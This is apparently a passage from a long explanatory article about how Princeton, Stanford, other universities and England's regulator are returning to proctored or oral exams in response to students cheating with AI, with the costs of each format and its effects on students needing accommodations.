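Professors can also send their choices to the committee anonymously. As of November 1, the committee still planned to present the patterns in "a future series of community conversations," according to Brown University's *GenAI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Phase 2 Committee* page. The results should show which rules professors prefer, although they will again come only from volunteers. Unless Brown adopts a default, a student taking four courses could have four different AI rules, or none in a course whose professor hasn't written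 one.

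## The return to supervised exams at other universities

Stanford and Princeton both voted in the spring of 2026 to allow proctors in exam rooms, weeks before Serrano's class became international news, so neither was responding to the publicity about Brown. Serrano's students took their midterm at home, while students at Princeton and Stanford could cheat in a classroom because the rules had kept proctors out.

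### Princeton's honor system

Since 1893, Princeton's Honor Code has required students who take an exam in class to sign a pledge that they haven't broken the code and to report anyone they suspect of cheating to the student-run Honor Committee. Professors stayed away during the exam and trusted students to "police themselves", in the words of the Princeton University Archives.

The ban on proctors was one line in the faculty rules and was never part of the code. Professors had imposed it on themselves, according to *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the proposal that ended the ban. As an exception, a student who took an exam apart from the rest of the class needed a proctor, because no classmates were there to report cheating.

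By 2026 the two deans doubted that students could still proctor one another. AI had made it easier to cheat in the exam room, and students could easily miss a classmate looking at a small device. Students also feared that their peers would shame them on social media for reporting someone, so many reported anonymously, which made it hard for the committee to follow up. Professors had also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, so the failing system now affected more of a student's grade.

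Economists would call this a public goods problem. Every honest student gains when somebody reports a cheater, but only the student who reports loses time during the exam and has trouble with friends afterwards. Each student therefore has a reason to leave the reporting to somebody else. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor, told Inside Higher Ed that "AI was the breaking point" and that much of the demand for change came from students who felt they could no longer enforce the code.

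*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that Princeton's faculty approved the proposal on May 11 with one vote against. Since July 1, teaching staff have had to supervise every in-class exam. Proctors take notes on anything suspicious and report it, but they don't interrupt students. The Honor Committee still decides each case and weighs a proctor's testimony like any other witness's.

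Jarrett and Gordin think a proctor's account could reduce mistakes, since it can clear a student as well as convict one. Serrano lacked this kind of evidence about individual students. But Princeton's new rule would not have covered his midterm, because it applies only to in-class exams. A different committee at Princeton handles cheating on take-home exams.

### The arguments for and against proctors

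Students were much more divided than professors. Isaac Bernstein, who chairs the student government's academics committee, surveyed 806 students and found 50.1% in favor of proctoring and 44.9% against, Bonette reports. The deans' proposal gives no figures, describing a majority as in favor or indifferent and the opponents as "a sizeable minority". This is accurate but doesn't show how close the result was. Even in a random sample of that size, a gap of five points could be due to chance.

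Most opponents appealed to trust. Several alumni wrote to Princeton's alumni magazine, including James Wright, class of 1958, who remembered "a tiny surge of pride" whenever he signed the pledge. *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), a guest essay in the student newspaper, The Daily Princetonian, framed the question as "what kind of community you are willing to live in". But a pledge protects honest students only if most others keep it or somebody reports those who don't. If neither happens, honest students' grades suffer.

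Murphy Sewall, class of 1964, objected that proctors don't change why students cheat. Sewall taught at public universities for 40 years and thinks students at places like Princeton cheat because of stress and competition with very able classmates. A student who can't cheat on the exam still has the same reason to cheat on the next paper or problem set.

Official records give little idea of how much cheating there was at Princeton. Cipriano (2025), in *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, reports that Princeton's Honor Committee found seven violations involving unauthorized material in in-person exams between 2015 and 2020, and 14, or fewer than three a year, between 2020 and 2025. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a rise that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. In a survey Cipriano cites, 25% of seniors in Princeton's arts and sciences program and 37% of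 those in engineering admitted using a language model on an assignment where it was forbidden.

Pranjal Modi, a student Cipriano interviewed, had an experience much like Serrano's midterm in an advanced engineering class. The first exam was take-home, and Modi thought it "kind of crazy" that the average was so high in such a difficult course. Modi and others in the class suspected that students had used AI. Many of Modi's friends now avoid courses with take-home exams, presumably because they expect to compete with people who cheat. Serrano suspects that take-home exams instead attracted students to his class at Brown, where enrollment tripled.

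On September 29, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) reported a further increase in such cases. The increase came before proctors returned, so it doesn't show whether they deter cheating. Next year's count may not show this either, because it could rise if proctors catch more cheaters, even if fewer students cheat.

Exam scores would be a better test, because if many students had been cheating in class, averages should fall in courses that otherwise stayed the same. David Siebert, class of 1981, expects them to: "Wait until you see how overall grades drop!" A fall as large as the one in ECON 1170 is unlikely, though, because a student sneaking looks at a phone among classmates gets much less help than one alone at home with a laptop.

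### Stanford and the University of Chicago

At Stanford, too, the rules relied on students to report each other. In 2023, Professor Richard Taylor proposed letting instructors proctor exams because the existing safeguards were insufficient, according to Stanford University (2023). The university started a pilot the following year. On April 23, 2026, the Faculty Senate voted unanimously to allow proctoring across the university (Stanford University, *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy*, 2026).

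Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer who helped run the pilot, told the senate that the old system put "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. Instructors in the pilot said proctoring helped them assess students and reduced frustration. One student called it "more of a fair level playing field." These are opinions, and Stanford's summary doesn't compare cheating rates with and without proctors.

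Since September 1, Stanford instructors have been allowed but not required to proctor exams. *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* recommends only that all sections of the same course follow the same practice. This suits a university where many courses have no exams, but unlike Princeton's policy, it lets instructors who are short of staff continue to give exams without proctors.

Staff and room availability limit supervised exams. *AIWG Exam Integrity Best Practices* (2025), from Stanford's Academic Integrity Working Group, advises instructors to assign seats at random and leave at least one or two empty between students. A class of 86 would need a room with roughly 170 to 260 seats. Stanford was considering evening exams to find enough large rooms, and Poehlmann called the change "a huge ask on faculty right now".

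In the 2026–27 academic year, the University of Chicago Law School is trying out a ban on laptops, tablets and phones in all core first-year classes, more out of concern for what students learn than to catch cheaters. The ban has exceptions for disabled students, designated note-takers and activities such as polls. Exams in these courses take place in class, without internet access, electronic files or apps. The same rules apply in elective courses unless the professor chooses otherwise.

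In *UChicago Law Unveils New AI Strategy*, William Hubbard, who chairs the University of Chicago Law School's AI committee, said that shortcuts are useful at work but "very, very damaging" in education, where people learn by doing things the hard way. The studies of students who let AI do their homework mostly support him. The evidence for the device ban itself is weaker. Some professors had already banned devices, and they and their students reported better discussions, but people who chose to try a ban may have been inclined to like it. The pilot still had months to run in December 2026.

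### Newer decisions

Other law schools have moved in the same direction. In June, the dean of the University of Texas law school told professors to treat the classroom as "the sole context" in which they can be certain that students are learning without AI (Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss*, 2026). The University of Toronto's law school chose a milder policy that lets each instructor decide whether to make classes laptop-free, but some students still objected (TaxProf Blog's *Toronto Law’s Laptop-Free Classrooms Have an AI Twist*).

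Some universities still rely on their honor codes. According to the faculty handbook quoted in Caltech's undated *Guide to Proctored Exams*, most exams there are take-home, and instructors who reserve a room for an exam should still stay out of it. A professor who wants to proctor should first consider discussing it with colleagues.

On November 11, England's national university regulator, the Office for Students, set out how it expects universities to keep assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean testing students without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). Universities that fall short could face sanctions, as EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) points out, while no American university discussed here faces similar pressure.

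The regulator had carried out research with Advance HE, an organization that supports university teaching. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes discussions with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff. Many courses had made their most important assessments robust, but students could use AI to complete others without having the skills being assessed. Some students felt pressured to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade. The discussions can show that these problems exist, but not how many assessments are affected.

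Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). Coate thinks such exams test students' skills poorly. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that the regulator's demand doesn't require universities to scrap coursework. Rust's reading is more practical, because a university needs some evidence of what each student can do alone but doesn't need it from every assignment. Coursework that helps students learn can continue even if it counts for little.

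### What can replace a take-home exam

The alternatives take different amounts of staff time. The table gives rough, illustrative figures for a class of 86, excluding the time spent writing questions. The figures are based on three proctors for a three-hour exam, plus a technician if students use computers, and 20 minutes to grade each exam. An oral exam lasts half an hour, with one examiner who grades on the spot. A paper takes 30 minutes to read and 15 to discuss. A project done with AI takes 45 minutes to grade, because the grader also has to work out what the student contributed.

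| Format | Hours supervising or talking to students | Hours grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home exam | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Handwritten exam | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Supervised computer exam | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| Oral exam | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Paper with a spoken defense | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| Project with AI allowed | 0 | 65 | 65 |

Handwritten exams measure what students remember and can work out alone in a fixed time. Cipriano reports that the Princeton biologist Daniel Notterman switched to blue books after becoming concerned that students were using "a robot" for the take-home midterm in a course on children's diseases. The format suits short proofs, which are tedious to type, but works less well for essays, because students can't easily rearrange what they have written.

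Supervised computer exams allow longer texts, programming and data analysis. Sag wants law schools to use software that cuts off internet access during exams. Without it, students can switch to another window, as Nadia Makuc, a Princeton senior who chaired the Honor Committee, told The Wall Street Journal in remarks quoted by Futurism. The software can't detect a second device, so the room still needs proctors. Unlike blue books, computers can also crash during an exam.

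Oral exams show whether students can explain an idea and answer questions they didn't expect. Unlike in a written exam, the examiner can also give a stuck student a hint and see how far they get. Michael Brinley, a historian at Princeton, now combines an oral midterm with in-class quizzes and an in-person final.

Oral exams take about as much total time as handwritten ones, because nothing remains to be graded, but they are harder to schedule. One examiner would need more than a week for 86 students, and those examined early can tell the others what to expect. In a year when ECON 1170 had only eight students, examining the whole class would have taken four hours. Oral exams also can't be anonymous, so an examiner's impression of a student may affect the grade, and some students who know the material freeze when they have to speak.

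A spoken defense lets students keep writing at home. At the University of Chicago Law School, every student will have to answer a professor's questions about the reasoning in their major research paper, either one-on-one or in a class presentation. This tests whether they understand the paper, but not whether they wrote it, since a student could study an AI-written paper carefully enough to defend it. That student would learn the argument but not how to develop one. The school also values the discussion itself because lawyers have to defend their ideas in person.

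**Assignments that allow AI** measure what a student and a chatbot can do together. Nap-yin Lau, a Princeton alumnus, described one such method in a comment on Cipriano's article. AI answers a question first, students criticize the answer and ask further questions until they are satisfied, and Lau grades their criticisms, their questions and the final answer. This is closer to how many people will work. But at home, students can have a second chatbot write the criticisms, and those who pay for a better model may get a better grade. The method would be more convincing in a supervised room, where the professor decides which AI everyone uses.

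### Long problems and research papers

The harder problems that Serrano valued in the take-home format don't fit easily into a timed exam. A three-hour exam with five questions leaves 36 minutes for each. A professor could set one very hard problem instead, but then a grade would depend heavily on whether a student happened to have the right idea during the exam.

Research papers are even harder to move into a classroom. The University of Chicago Law School considered having students write under supervision, but concluded that they would lose the experience of "sustained and independent effort across hours, days, and weeks". David Bell, a historian at Princeton, dropped a take-home midterm paper but kept the final research paper, which he considered "too important an assignment to get rid of". He relied on students to write it themselves.

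Sag describes tests in which law professors at the University of Maryland gave their own final exams to successive OpenAI models, and by 2026 the answers were in the A range. This casts doubt on Bell's view in October 2025 that AI could write a B-level paper but not an A-level one, so ambitious students would soon see its limits. But the tests used exams rather than research papers, and Sag admits to having no easy answer for seminars and legal writing.

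Supervised exams can also increase the temptation to cheat. According to Caltech's *In-Person, Proctored Exam Guide*, students have more incentive to cheat when a few exams decide most of the grade. Serrano's new rules have this drawback because homework counts for nothing, which makes each exam matter more and good supervision more important.

### Extra time and separate rooms

Take-home exams had the advantage of giving students practically unlimited time, so those who read or write slowly needed no special arrangements. Many students need such arrangements for timed exams. A third of the students in Sag's property law class had extra time, usually 50% more and occasionally double.

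Sag, who has dyslexia and ADHD, objects to exams that turn extra time into a large advantage, though he doesn't want to abolish extra time itself. He argues that it tends to raise scores for all students, with or without a disability. In an open-book exam that rewards every correct statement, it lets students copy out more of their notes. One student with double time told him that without a word limit he would have written 6,000 words instead of 1,500. Competitive students who see this advantage have a reason to seek a diagnosis, even if they are honest about their difficulties.

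Typing speed has a similar effect. Sag cites a study in which law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute. At those speeds, the slowest student would need almost five hours to type 6,000 words, and the fastest less than one. With a limit of 1,500 words, the slowest would need about 71 minutes and the fastest 14, leaving both plenty of time to think in a three-hour exam. Sag therefore recommends supervised, closed-book exams with strict word limits.

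This would help less in a course like ECON 1170. Proofs are short, and students spend most of their time looking for them, so a student with double time could recover from a false start that would ruin another student's exam. The nearest equivalent to a word limit would be to give everyone three hours for an exam that most students could finish in two. But that exam would need fewer or easier questions, and Serrano had wanted harder ones.

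Students who need a separate room are in the same position as those taking an exam at home if nobody supervises them. Sag has heard from students that others bragged about using AI in such rooms. He acknowledges that this is hearsay, but thinks the belief that students cheat this way does damage in itself. Stanford University wants to move as many of these exams as possible to a central testing center, which could supervise students from many courses together. Instructors there said they needed the center to expand quickly.

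Closed exams also take away help that some students use legitimately. Fleming and Harrison-Graves found that AI tools can make learning easier for some disabled students and for those whose first language isn't English. A proctored exam without AI has to offer these students other support, or it will partly measure their difficulty with reading and writing.

### Students who fear the classroom

None of these formats fully provides the relief that Serrano wanted to give in the spring of 2026. But Brown could have supervised frightened students away from a crowded hall, in a small room in another building or through an oral exam in a professor's office. Giving ten students each a room and a proctor for three hours would have taken 30 hours of staff time, which is a lot for one course but feasible.

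The greater burden would have fallen on the students. To get a separate room a few months after the attack, they would probably have had to tell somebody that they were afraid, and perhaps provide a doctor's letter. The take-home exam helped everyone without requiring anyone to ask. A university with enough rooms and proctors could come close to that by letting any student choose the small room without giving a reason.

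### Glasses and calculators with AI

Students can still cheat in supervised exams. Svrluga describes ordinary-looking calculators with cameras and generative AI, one sold with the slogan "Snap. Solve. Done." Eyeglasses with similar technology can give a student answers without the professor noticing. On March 5, the day of Serrano's midterm, Times Higher Education's *In-person classes aren't safe from the AI cheating boom* (2026) reported that one professor was surprised by how easily students could cheat on class participation and some exams.

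Calculators are easier to control than glasses, since a university can hand out its own calculators and a course on proofs doesn't need any. Many students can't read the exam without their glasses, and a proctor who inspects every pair will sometimes embarrass an innocent student. Oral exams offer some protection, because follow-up questions leave little time to consult a device.

A proctored exam that students can secretly cheat on may be worse than a take-home exam in one respect, because professors and employers will trust the scores. Such cheating was evidently not widespread in Serrano's classroom in May, since the 59 students averaged 48.6 and would have scored higher if many of them had had a working chatbot in their glasses.
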